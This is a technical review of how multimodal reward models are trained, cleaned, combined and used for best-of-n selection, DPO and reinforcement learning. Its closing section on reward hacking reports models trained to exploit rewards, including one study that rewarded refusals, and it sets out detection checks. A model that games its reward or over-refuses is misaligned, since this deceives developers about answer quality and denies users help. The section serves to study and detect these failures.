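|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| With five uncleaned datasets | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| With three cleaned datasets | 869,000 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| With all five cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

With the uncleaned data, the model got about 240 more pairs wrong on Multimodal RewardBench and 15 more wrong on VL-RewardBench, but 14 more right on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The last is a sample of MM-RLHF, one of the five added datasets. The first round of cleaning left out MM-RLHF, and the model scored 82.4% on this benchmark. The second round included it, and the score rose to 89.4%. Training pairs that overlap with the benchmarks were removed, so the most likely cause of the rise is that the training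 and test pairs share prompt sources, answer-writing models and annotators. A developer who averaged the three benchmark scores would have seen a rise from 81.0% to 81.7% with the uncleaned data and kept it.

The benefit of the cleaned data is just as uneven. Compared with the model trained on the initial data, the model trained on the final mix judged about 55 more pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench, which takes many of its pairs from the same public datasets as the training data, and 8 more on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has its own labels, the 459,000 extra training pairs made no difference. Cleaning prevented the damage, but there is little evidence that the model learned anything transferable from the public data.

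### Why extra pairs can do harm

Purely random label errors are less dangerous than they seem. If each label has the same chance ε of being wrong, and P is the true probability that people prefer the first answer, the data show this probability instead:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

With P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, P′ is 0.68. The preference looks weaker, but the same answer still wins, so a model with enough data would learn the right order.

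Real errors are spread unevenly across pairs. *CleanRM* (2026), which trains text reward models on noisy labels with the help of a few clean ones, argues that error rates differ substantially from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found errors in public text datasets regardless of who or what labelled them. Suppose a judge can't read small print in charts and picks the longer answer instead, which makes 60% of its labels wrong on those questions. Then P′ is 0.44, and more data from this judge only reinforces the wrong order in the reward model. The judge's average error rate could still be low if such charts are rare.

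Adding data can also reverse a preference even when no label is wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in which both answers are correct but one is more detailed, and the labels favour the more detailed answer in 70% of pairs. The developer adds 30,000 similar pairs from a dataset whose labels favour brevity, with the more detailed answer preferred in only 40% of pairs. The more detailed answer is now preferred in 47.5% of the 40,000 pairs, so the reward model learns a slight preference for shorter answers.

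VLFeedback supplied about two thirds of the pairs that *DT2IT-MRM* added. Training on the uncleaned mix gave a score of 74.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 74.9% from VLFeedback alone, even though half the mix was data that had scored 79.3%. The paper didn't add the datasets one at a time, so its results can't show which ones lowered the score.

Adding more pairs of the same kind may also fail to fix a weakness, such as the poor visual reasoning of HPSv3, a reward model for generated images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* proposes mixing in pairs converted from existing question-answering data, each showing one image with a correct text and an incorrect one. Both sides use the same image, so its style can't explain the label.

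### The cleaning loop

*DT2IT-MRM* cleaned RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback in a first round and WildVision and MM-RLHF in a second. Each round has these steps:

1. Several reward models vote on every pair, which gives it a preference strength. The strength is negative if they favour the answer labelled as worse.
2. Among the pairs with negative strength, the half with the lowest values have their labels flipped.
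3. The reward model from the previous round scores every pair. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays.
4. If it disagrees, several vision-language models compare the two answers in both orders. The majority verdict becomes the label, and a tie removes the pair.
5. A new reward model trains on the old and new data together. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 on the whole collection, and the final model for the round trains on the result.

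This costs much less than asking a proprietary model to relabel everything, because the vision-language models judge only the disputed pairs. The cleaned mix has 13,000 (1.4%) fewer pairs than the uncleaned one. Removing so few pairs could hardly raise accuracy by five points, so most of the improvement must come from changed labels.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning text preference data and found that flipping labels is riskier than removing pairs. In one method, six public reward models voted on each pair, and when the majority rejected a label, Yeh and Li either removed the pair or flipped the label. They trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with direct preference optimisation and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

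| Text dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs worked better than flipping them on all four datasets, and flipping was worse than no cleaning on three. A reward model may favour data that other reward models have cleaned, but GPT-4o also judged removal better each time. The size of the effect is less certain. Removing only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six models rejected gave 3.27, while removing a larger set that included them gave 8.48.

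*DT2IT-MRM* flips fewer labels than this and checks them afterwards, so the comparison isn't exact. But the check can miss wrong flips. If the voting models share a text-only shortcut, they can flip a correct label. If the reward model in step 3 has the same shortcut, its preference matches the flipped label, and the pair doesn't reach the vision-language models that might have caught the mistake.

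### What a filter throws away

A reward model filters data least reliably on tasks it hasn't learned, and developers often add data to cover those tasks. Suppose 90% of the labels in a new dataset are correct. The reward model ranks 95% of the dataset's photograph pairs correctly but only 60% of its chart pairs, and the model's errors are independent of the label errors. The developer keeps only the pairs where the model agrees with the label.

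| | Photographs | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 86% | 58% |
| Correct labels among the pairs kept | 99% | 93% |
| Correct labels among the pairs discarded | 32% | 86% |

The filter works well on photographs, where most of the labels it discards are wrong. On charts, it discards 42% of the pairs, six out of seven of which are correctly labeled. These correctly labeled pairs are also the most useful for training, because the Bradley-Terry loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

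The fourth step of the cleaning loop reduces this risk by having vision-language models recheck disputed pairs rather than discarding them immediately. This works only if the models can do the task. *DT2IT-MRM* reports one overall score per benchmark for each round, so its results can't show whether cleaning helped some tasks at the expense of others.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) asked people to check samples of text preference pairs whose labels a filter had kept or flipped. When the filter was an older eight-billion-parameter reward model, people agreed with 69% of the kept labels but only 57% of the flipped ones, so 43% of the flips replaced a label that people thought was right. With a 27-billion-parameter model, people agreed with 72% of the kept labels and 61% of the flipped ones. People agreed much more often with the project's own filter, which uses two stronger reward models.

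Another approach is to judge a pair by its effect on validation data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) estimates whether training on a pair would raise or lower the loss on a validation set. The developer can choose validation pairs that match the intended use, so an unfamiliar chart pair can score well if it helps with other charts. The paper calls the method promising but tests it on only one small text dataset because the calculation takes so much computation. The optimal-transport selection in *RoVRM* also compares gradients with those of target data, but not to find wrong labels.

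### Selecting pairs by entropy

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, filter by the model's uncertainty and ignore the label. Their reward model is generative. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns to reason about preferences from 100,000 worked judgments. It then reads each candidate pair, writes its reasoning and names the better answer. The entropy of that final token is:

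e = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The entropy e is the sum of −p_k ln p_k over every token k in the vocabulary, where p_k is the token's probability. If the model gives 98% to one answer and 2% to the other, e is 0.10. If it gives 60% and 40%, e is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. On 80,000 preference pairs, accuracy fell as entropy rose.

The researchers applied this to 17,000 difficult pairs, which GPT-4o had needed several attempts to judge correctly. They kept the 2,500 with the lowest entropy, about 15%, and used them for reinforcement learning. In the full method, training goes through the pairs from lowest entropy to highest in each of 20 passes. These are the results on VL-RewardBench:

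| Reinforcement learning data | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| All 17,000 pairs | 54.7 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| 2,500 pairs, unsorted | 58.6 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 |
| 2,500 pairs, sorted | 60.2 | 76.5 | 88.3 | 77.2 |

Selection alone matched the full dataset overall with far fewer pairs, but the reasoning score rose by almost 16 points while the hallucination score fell by 8. The overall score improved only after the pairs were sorted, and without a run on all 17,000 pairs in sorted order, it isn't clear how much of that gain depended on selection. Training on 2,500 pairs from the middle of the entropy range gave 68.0%, and training on the 2,500 with the highest entropy gave 69.0%, both slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. Selecting pairs by entropy averaged over the whole written judgment also worked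 poorly, giving 69.4%, perhaps because the few uncertain words are outweighed by many predictable ones.

Low entropy means that the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. The filter keeps easy pairs with wrong labels and pairs that the model judges confidently by using a shortcut. Unfamiliar tasks are likely to produce high entropy, so a developer who keeps only the 15% of the data with the lowest entropy could lose some of these tasks completely.

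Yang and colleagues report 84.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, five points above *DT2IT-MRM*. They used R1-Reward's data and training algorithm, and compared their model with R1-Reward's published scores, which are disputed. The paper doesn't mention shuffling the answers in its tests, so the five-point lead needs confirming with the answers in both orders.

### 2.8 million pairs or 929,000

For *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues selected whole datasets instead of cleaning individual pairs. After training a model on each candidate dataset, they dropped MMIF, SHP, OmniAlign-V and the larger of two versions of UltraFeedback. The model trained on OmniAlign-V's 120,000 pairs had scored 30.4% on Multimodal RewardBench. The seven remaining datasets contain about 2.8 million pairs, three times as many as *DT2IT-MRM* uses.

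*BaseReward* ranks 75.2% of all the test pairs correctly and *DT2IT-MRM* ranks 80.5% correctly, but *DT2IT-MRM* starts from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When it starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as *BaseReward* does, its accuracy is about 79.0%, calculated from its benchmark scores. The better starting model accounts for about 1.5 points of the 5.3-point gap.

Cleaning doesn't explain all of the remaining difference. With the same starting model, *DT2IT-MRM* leads by 4.9 points on Multimodal RewardBench, and two thirds of that lead comes from safety (96.9% against 81.5%) and general correctness (77.7% against 65.7%). Its initial data include prompts from a dedicated safety dataset, so part of its advantage comes from better coverage.

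The *BaseReward* mix is also less varied than its size suggests. MMPR supplies about 70% of the pairs, or roughly 90 in each training batch of 128. The R1-Reward data, which did better on general preference, supply about nine per batch. Sampling each dataset in proportion to the square root of its size would reduce MMPR's share to 40% without removing any pairs. Whether this helps depends on the target, so it needs testing.

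### One reward model or several

Reward models have different strengths depending on their training data and pretrained model, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried combining them. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the same seven datasets and averaged the two models' scores for each answer.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Average of two text benchmarks |
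|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 72.6 | 90.6 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.9 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 81.1 |
| Average of both | 83.4 | 71.5 | 92.9 | 80.7 |

The ensemble's reported average across the three multimodal benchmarks is 82.6%, compared with 81.0% for the better single model. This average weights each benchmark equally. When every test pair is weighted equally instead, the ensemble scores about 74.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone about 74.6%, so the ensemble takes twice as much compute to run and ranks no more pairs correctly. The ensemble is more attractive if it also has to judge text-only answers. Adding a third model, trained only on text, raised the text average to 82.7% and left the multimodal scores unchanged.

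Weighting the models by their accuracy or confidence on 1,000 validation pairs worked less well than plain averaging. Those pairs came from the training datasets, so they measured performance on familiar data. Weights based on pairs from the intended use might work better. Plain averaging also has a weakness, because it gives more influence to models whose scores are more spread out. If one model scores answer A 0.5 higher than answer B, and another scores B 2 points higher than A, the average favors B, even if the second model's gap is larger only because its scores are always four times as large.

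Using a separate reward model for each kind of request avoids averaging across them. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model from Xiaomi, describes a text-only reward model built on the company's language model and a multimodal one built on MiMo-VL itself. A router sends each answer to a reward model or rule according to the task and puts all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward models' preference data use the same prompts as the later reinforcement learning, which keeps the data close to the target distribution. The report doesn't compare separate reward models with a single one, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues' results on text support separating them.

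*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) divides the work much further, with separate rules or judges for mathematics, charts, reading text, locating objects and other domains. In mathematics, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer. When the task is to copy text from an image, they aren't, and the reward is:

1 − (number of character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

Turning "43.0" into "43" takes two edits, and the longer text has four characters, so the reward is 0.5. A general reward model would have to learn this distinction from examples. But every domain needs its own good checker. When the team trained on all domains together with a careful checker for science and mathematics but a flawed one for questions about several images, performance collapsed in every domain. They recommend writing unit tests for each checker based on the model's actual answers.

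*Omni-Reward* uses a single model and puts a written criterion, such as a preference for short answers, in its system message. The reward becomes r(c, x, q, y), where c is the criterion. In the earlier example, where fuller answers were preferred 70% of the time in one dataset and 40% in another, a model given the criterion can learn both preferences instead of a blend. To create the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write a criterion that supports one of the two answers in an existing pair, then had three other models check that the label followed from it. This produced 69,000 pairs, of which 28,000 concern written answers about images. They were used alongside 248,000 ordinary pairs.

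Removing the 69,000 pairs lowered accuracy on written answers about images, with ties allowed, from 60.2% to 49.8%, below the untrained model's 51.9%. Every question in this test comes with a criterion, so the result shows that a reward model needs training to use one. It doesn't show that stated criteria improve judgment on ordinary requests, where someone has to supply the criterion first. Adding a criterion also doesn't correct a wrong label.

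### An order of decisions

Cleaning, mixing and splitting affect one another, so the order in which a developer does them matters:

1. Set aside test pairs from the intended use, with human labels and enough pairs to score each important task separately. None of the later choices can be checked without them.
2. Train a small model on an equal-sized sample of each candidate dataset. Drop any dataset that helps with none of the important tasks.
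3. Read a sample of the pairs on which datasets or judges disagree. If the labels are wrong, clean them. If they follow different standards, state the criterion or choose the standard that users want.
4. Filter each task separately, so that one cut-off doesn't empty the unfamiliar ones. Remove disputed pairs by default, and flip labels only where people have checked a sample of the flips. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points. Send disputed pairs from rare tasks to people.
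5. Set the proportions according to the target, then add the datasets one at a time. Keep each addition only if it improves the test scores on tasks that matter, whatever it does to the public average.
6. Split the reward only where a single model still fails. Use a rule where the answer is checkable and a text-only reward model where there is no image. Try an ensemble last, since it multiplies the cost of every score.

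## Using the reward model to select and train answers

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still pick bad answers. Pairwise accuracy averages over typical pairs, whereas selection and training favour the highest-scoring answers, including those the model overrates.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its top scores to answers with a certain flaw. If 2% of answers have the flaw, only 3.9% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so the model still ranks about 96% of pairs correctly. But if the developer samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 73% chance that at least one is flawed, and so that a flawed answer will be kept. With eight samples, the chance is 15%.

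### How far best-of-n moves the answers

Best-of-n leaves the vision-language model's weights alone but changes which answers users receive. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p_n / p) over the selected answers. Here p is the probability that the model writes an answer in a single attempt, and p_n is the probability that best-of-n returns it. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, it obeys this bound:

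KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.20 for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64. To derive it, let u be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The divergence is then:

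∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n, with u running from 0 to 1

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, selection can at most make it always say "yes", a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so it is more accurate for long descriptions than for short answers to visual questions.

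The bound doesn't depend on how good the reward model is. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. Wins are judged by the reward model's own scores, so a model that scores wrong answers higher can reach the same figure.

Best-of-n partly limits the damage from a weak reward model, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a weak reward model can do more damage, as in *RoVRM*. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model, so that a change is favored only if it adds more reward than penalty.

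### Selecting from 64 answers and from four

Li, Wen and colleagues tested how well their reward models select answers, using the standard and reweighted versions trained on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, each reward model selected one, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o also received the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
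|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

All six reward models improved the hallucination score. But compared with sampling one answer and using no reward model, the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points, and the standard POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7. These two models had correctly ranked 87% and 100%, respectively, of held-out pairs from their own datasets.

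Reweighting improved all nine scores, which is more convincing than any single difference on a benchmark as small as LLaVA-Bench. For the two models that had lowered scores when used for selection, reweighting raised the scores to slightly above those without selection. Li, Wen and colleagues also found that the reweighted models held up better as the number of samples grew.

Selection can do harm with far fewer samples. *DT2IT-MRM* sampled four answers per question from each of three vision-language models and compared its own reward model with two earlier ones. These are the MM-Vet scores:

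| Reward model | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 46.2 | 57.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 52.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 54.6 | 51.9 | 54.9 |
| The paper's own model | 61.4 | 56.2 | 58.7 |

Both earlier reward models helped the two weaker vision-language models and hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Skywork-VL Reward lowered Qwen's MM-Vet score by 2.9 points but raised its score on LLaVA-Wilder, another set of open-ended requests, from 70.6 to 78.8. The paper's own reward model raised InternVL2.5-8B's score by 10.2 points but Qwen's by only 0.9. A stronger vision-language model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the reward model has to detect subtler ones. Developers should therefore repeat the test whenever they change the vision-language model.

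Part of Qwen's drop could come from sampling the four answers at a temperature of 0.9, which makes word choice more random and can lower answer quality before any selection. The fairest baseline is a random choice among the same four answers.

A reward model that is better at selecting answers may also be less useful for training. *DT2IT-MRM* used the same three reward models to build preference pairs and trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on those pairs with DPO. When the reward models selected among this model's answers, Skywork-VL Reward scored higher on LLaVA-Bench than InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward (79.4 against 75.6), but it scored lower when they were used for training (80.6 against 82.5). The paper's own reward model scored highest in both experiments, with 86.6 for selection and 84.6 for training. The reversal is weak evidence, because the score of LLaVA-OneVision-7B alone also differed between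 the experiments, from 74.6 in the selection experiment to 78.7 in the training one.

### LLaVA-RLHF

LLaVA-RLHF, an early vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, used training prompts that didn't match its preference data. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons between answers in conversations about images. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any.

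The reinforcement learning used 50,000 opening questions from similar conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. For almost a third of the prompts, the reward model had to judge answers to a kind of question that its preference data didn't cover. Extra sentences may make an answer in a conversation more helpful, but they add nothing to a multiple-choice answer if the chosen letter is wrong.

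In early experiments, the vision-language model earned more reward by writing longer answers, without hallucinating less. Sun and colleagues blame a weak reward model that sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and they didn't test whether the mismatch in prompts contributed. They made three changes:

1. The reward model received facts about the image as text, both when it was learning and when it was scoring. For photographs from COCO, these were five human captions. For the multiple-choice questions, they were three explanations written by annotators. If an answer mentions a dog that none of the captions mentions, the reward model has a written reason to doubt it.
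2. A wrong choice on a multiple-choice or yes/no question incurred a penalty, whatever the reward model's score.
3. Every answer incurred a penalty that grew with its length in tokens.

The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
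| Before reinforcement learning | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary reward | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Reward with added facts and penalties | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Training with the ordinary reward from the larger reward model made the trained model much better at conversation but worse at multiple-choice questions, and it hallucinated as much as before. A reward model that had learned only from conversations would be expected to have this effect, but a general loss of ability from reinforcement learning could also look the same. The revised reward recovered 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost on MMBench and improved the hallucination score. Because the captions and the correctness penalty were introduced together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

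The captions work well in training because the developer can choose images that already have them. They are less useful for best-of-n on a user's own photograph, because a person or a model would first have to caption it.

### Combining a reward model with exact answers

Two years later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested their *BaseReward* model in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about fine visual details, charts and reasoning, all with known answers. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled eight answers to each question and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

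*BaseReward* compared four rewards. The first, a rule, gave 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise. The second was the *BaseReward* model's score. The third, a hybrid, gave 1 for an exact match and otherwise converted the model's score to a number between 0 and 1. The fourth came from R1-Reward, which compares answers in pairs and so needed 56 comparisons for every eight answers, while the *BaseReward* model needed only eight scores.

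| Reward | Hallucination | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision win rate | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1 | 77.7 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| Rule | 46.3 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| *BaseReward* | 45.4 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Hybrid | 47.5 | 78.6 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

Training with the rule improved mathematics but made the model worse at conversation. Training with *BaseReward* improved conversation but lowered the MathVista score by 0.9 points, even though *BaseReward* had ranked 82.7% of the mathematics pairs in Multimodal RewardBench correctly. A drop that small could be noise, but *BaseReward*'s accuracy on those pairs did not appear to make the model better at mathematics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that *BaseReward* beat R1-Reward on every benchmark, but in their results it was slightly behind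 on MMBench and MathVista.

The hybrid was best or tied for best on eight of the paper's nine measures. A developer with some checkable prompts should probably start with it, but its formula makes the advantage of a correct answer depend partly on an arbitrary constant. Suppose two wrong answers to a question have *BaseReward* scores of 3 and 1, which the formula converts to 0.95 and 0.73. If every score for that question were 3 points lower, the Bradley-Terry loss would be the same, but the wrong answers would get 0.50 and 0.12. Capping the reward for wrong answers at, say, 0.5 would guarantee a clear gap between correct and wrong answers.

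### What direct preference optimisation inherits

In DPO, the implicit reward for an answer y to prompt q about image x is:

r(x, q, y) = β ln( π(y | x, q) / π₀(y | x, q) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and β controls how far π may drift from π₀. DPO puts this reward into the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so faults in the preference data affect the vision-language model directly.

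Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on three public datasets:

| Training data | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 |

RLHF-V reduced hallucination the most but also hurt other performance the most. It lowered the MM-Vet score by almost 7 points, and a reward model trained on it also lowered MM-Vet in the best-of-64 test. POVID lowered LLaVA-Bench in both experiments. The two studies used different vision-language models and methods, so the data are the most likely common cause. Using 5,000 POVID pairs instead of 17,000 limited the change, giving an MM-Vet score of 43.39.

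To separate the effect of RLHF-V's prompts from that of its answers and labels, Amirloo and colleagues kept the prompts but had the model write new answers during training. The larger LLaVA 1.6-34B judged these answers. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 70.58 to 79.66 and the MM-Vet score from 37.16 to 41.01, which means much of the damage had come from the dataset's original answers and labels.

Amirloo and colleagues also trained separate reward models, with worse results. A reward model based on LLaVA 1.6-7B ranked 99% of held-out POVID pairs correctly, but the answers collapsed when they used it for reinforcement learning. It ranked 34% of RLHF-V pairs correctly. They suspect that it had learned to recognise original answers, which are the chosen side in POVID and the rejected side in RLHF-V.

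Training with a reward model built from VLFeedback was stable but didn't reliably beat DPO. Runs that reached a higher reward produced no better models than runs that stayed closer to the original model. The prompts also had their own effect. Training used POVID's images and prompts, and although the reward came from VLFeedback, the pattern of gains and losses resembled that of DPO on POVID.

In text-only models, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected answers matters relatively little. But a chosen answer from a stronger model isn't always more useful. In Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, training with chosen answers from the fairly weak LLaVA 1.5-7B gave a score of 88.64 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 86.77 for answers from GPT-4V. The LLaVA answers had ranked best among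 several models' answers to the same prompt, so they weren't typical of that model.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025), another study of text-only models, compared preference pairs sampled from the model being trained with pairs from other sources. The model's own answers helped mainly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and made little difference in creative writing. If this also holds for images, a developer with a limited budget should first collect the model's own answers to questions involving charts and calculations.

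*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* ran DPO on MMPR, whose answers came from a project on the InternVL models. Training converged slowly, with unstable gradients, because the answers didn't match what the model being trained would write. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers before DPO made training more stable. However, this fine-tuning doesn't make the data more like the requests users will make.

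### Signs of reward hacking

The clearest warning sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while scores on held-out requests fall. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this pattern in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse requests about images, using a crude reward rule that favoured refusals. The two-billion-parameter model's reward rose steadily, but a much larger judge model rated its answers 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than before the training. The rewards in this study came from automatic checks, not learned preferences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to learned reward models, but the same ways of measuring it can be used for them.

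The held-out requests should follow the target distribution. People should score the model's answers to them, or the developer should check the answers against known ones, since a judge model may share the reward model's biases. The developer should score several checkpoints during training and keep the one with the best held-out score, even if a later one has a higher reward.

When Yao and colleagues gave their 32-billion-parameter model a better reward, which also compared answers with a reference, the average rating rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of the answers got worse. Their most useful measure is the failure rate among prompts on which training raised the reward. Suppose that after training, 20% of answers to 1,000 held-out prompts are bad. If the reward rose on 500 of those prompts and 150 of the new answers to them are bad, the failure rate there is 30%, compared with 10% on the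 rest, so the reward is rising disproportionately on bad answers.

Answer length is easier to track, and a developer can measure it for each task at every checkpoint. If answers to yes/no questions grow from five words to fifty, the reward model probably favours length. A fall in length can also be a warning, because short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, as Sun and colleagues note. A hallucination test therefore needs a helpfulness test alongside it.

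A reward model trained on descriptions may also teach the vision-language model to describe the picture instead of answering the question, which a hallucination score won't reveal. To check for this, the developer can ask questions that have short answers and count the replies that never give an answer. The developer can also test the reward model before using it to train the vision-language model, with pairs of a correct one-word answer and an accurate paragraph that ignores the question.

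Rewarding visual detail can increase reward hacking. Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning things in the image, checked by keyword matching, and the share of answers classed as reward hacking rose at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On chart questions, where a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, the share fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the drop to the more reliable check, although the task had also changed.

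The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from language alone as a primary pattern of reward hacking in multimodal models. A developer can check for this by swapping in unrelated images and measuring what share of answers stays the same. If that share grows during training, the model is relying less on the images.

Some of these problems show up before any reinforcement learning. The developer can sample 64 answers to each held-out request, use the reward model to pick the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and score the chosen answers for each sample size. If quality peaks at 16 and drops at 64, the reward model is overrating some of the vision-language model's answers, and reinforcement learning would make those answers more common.
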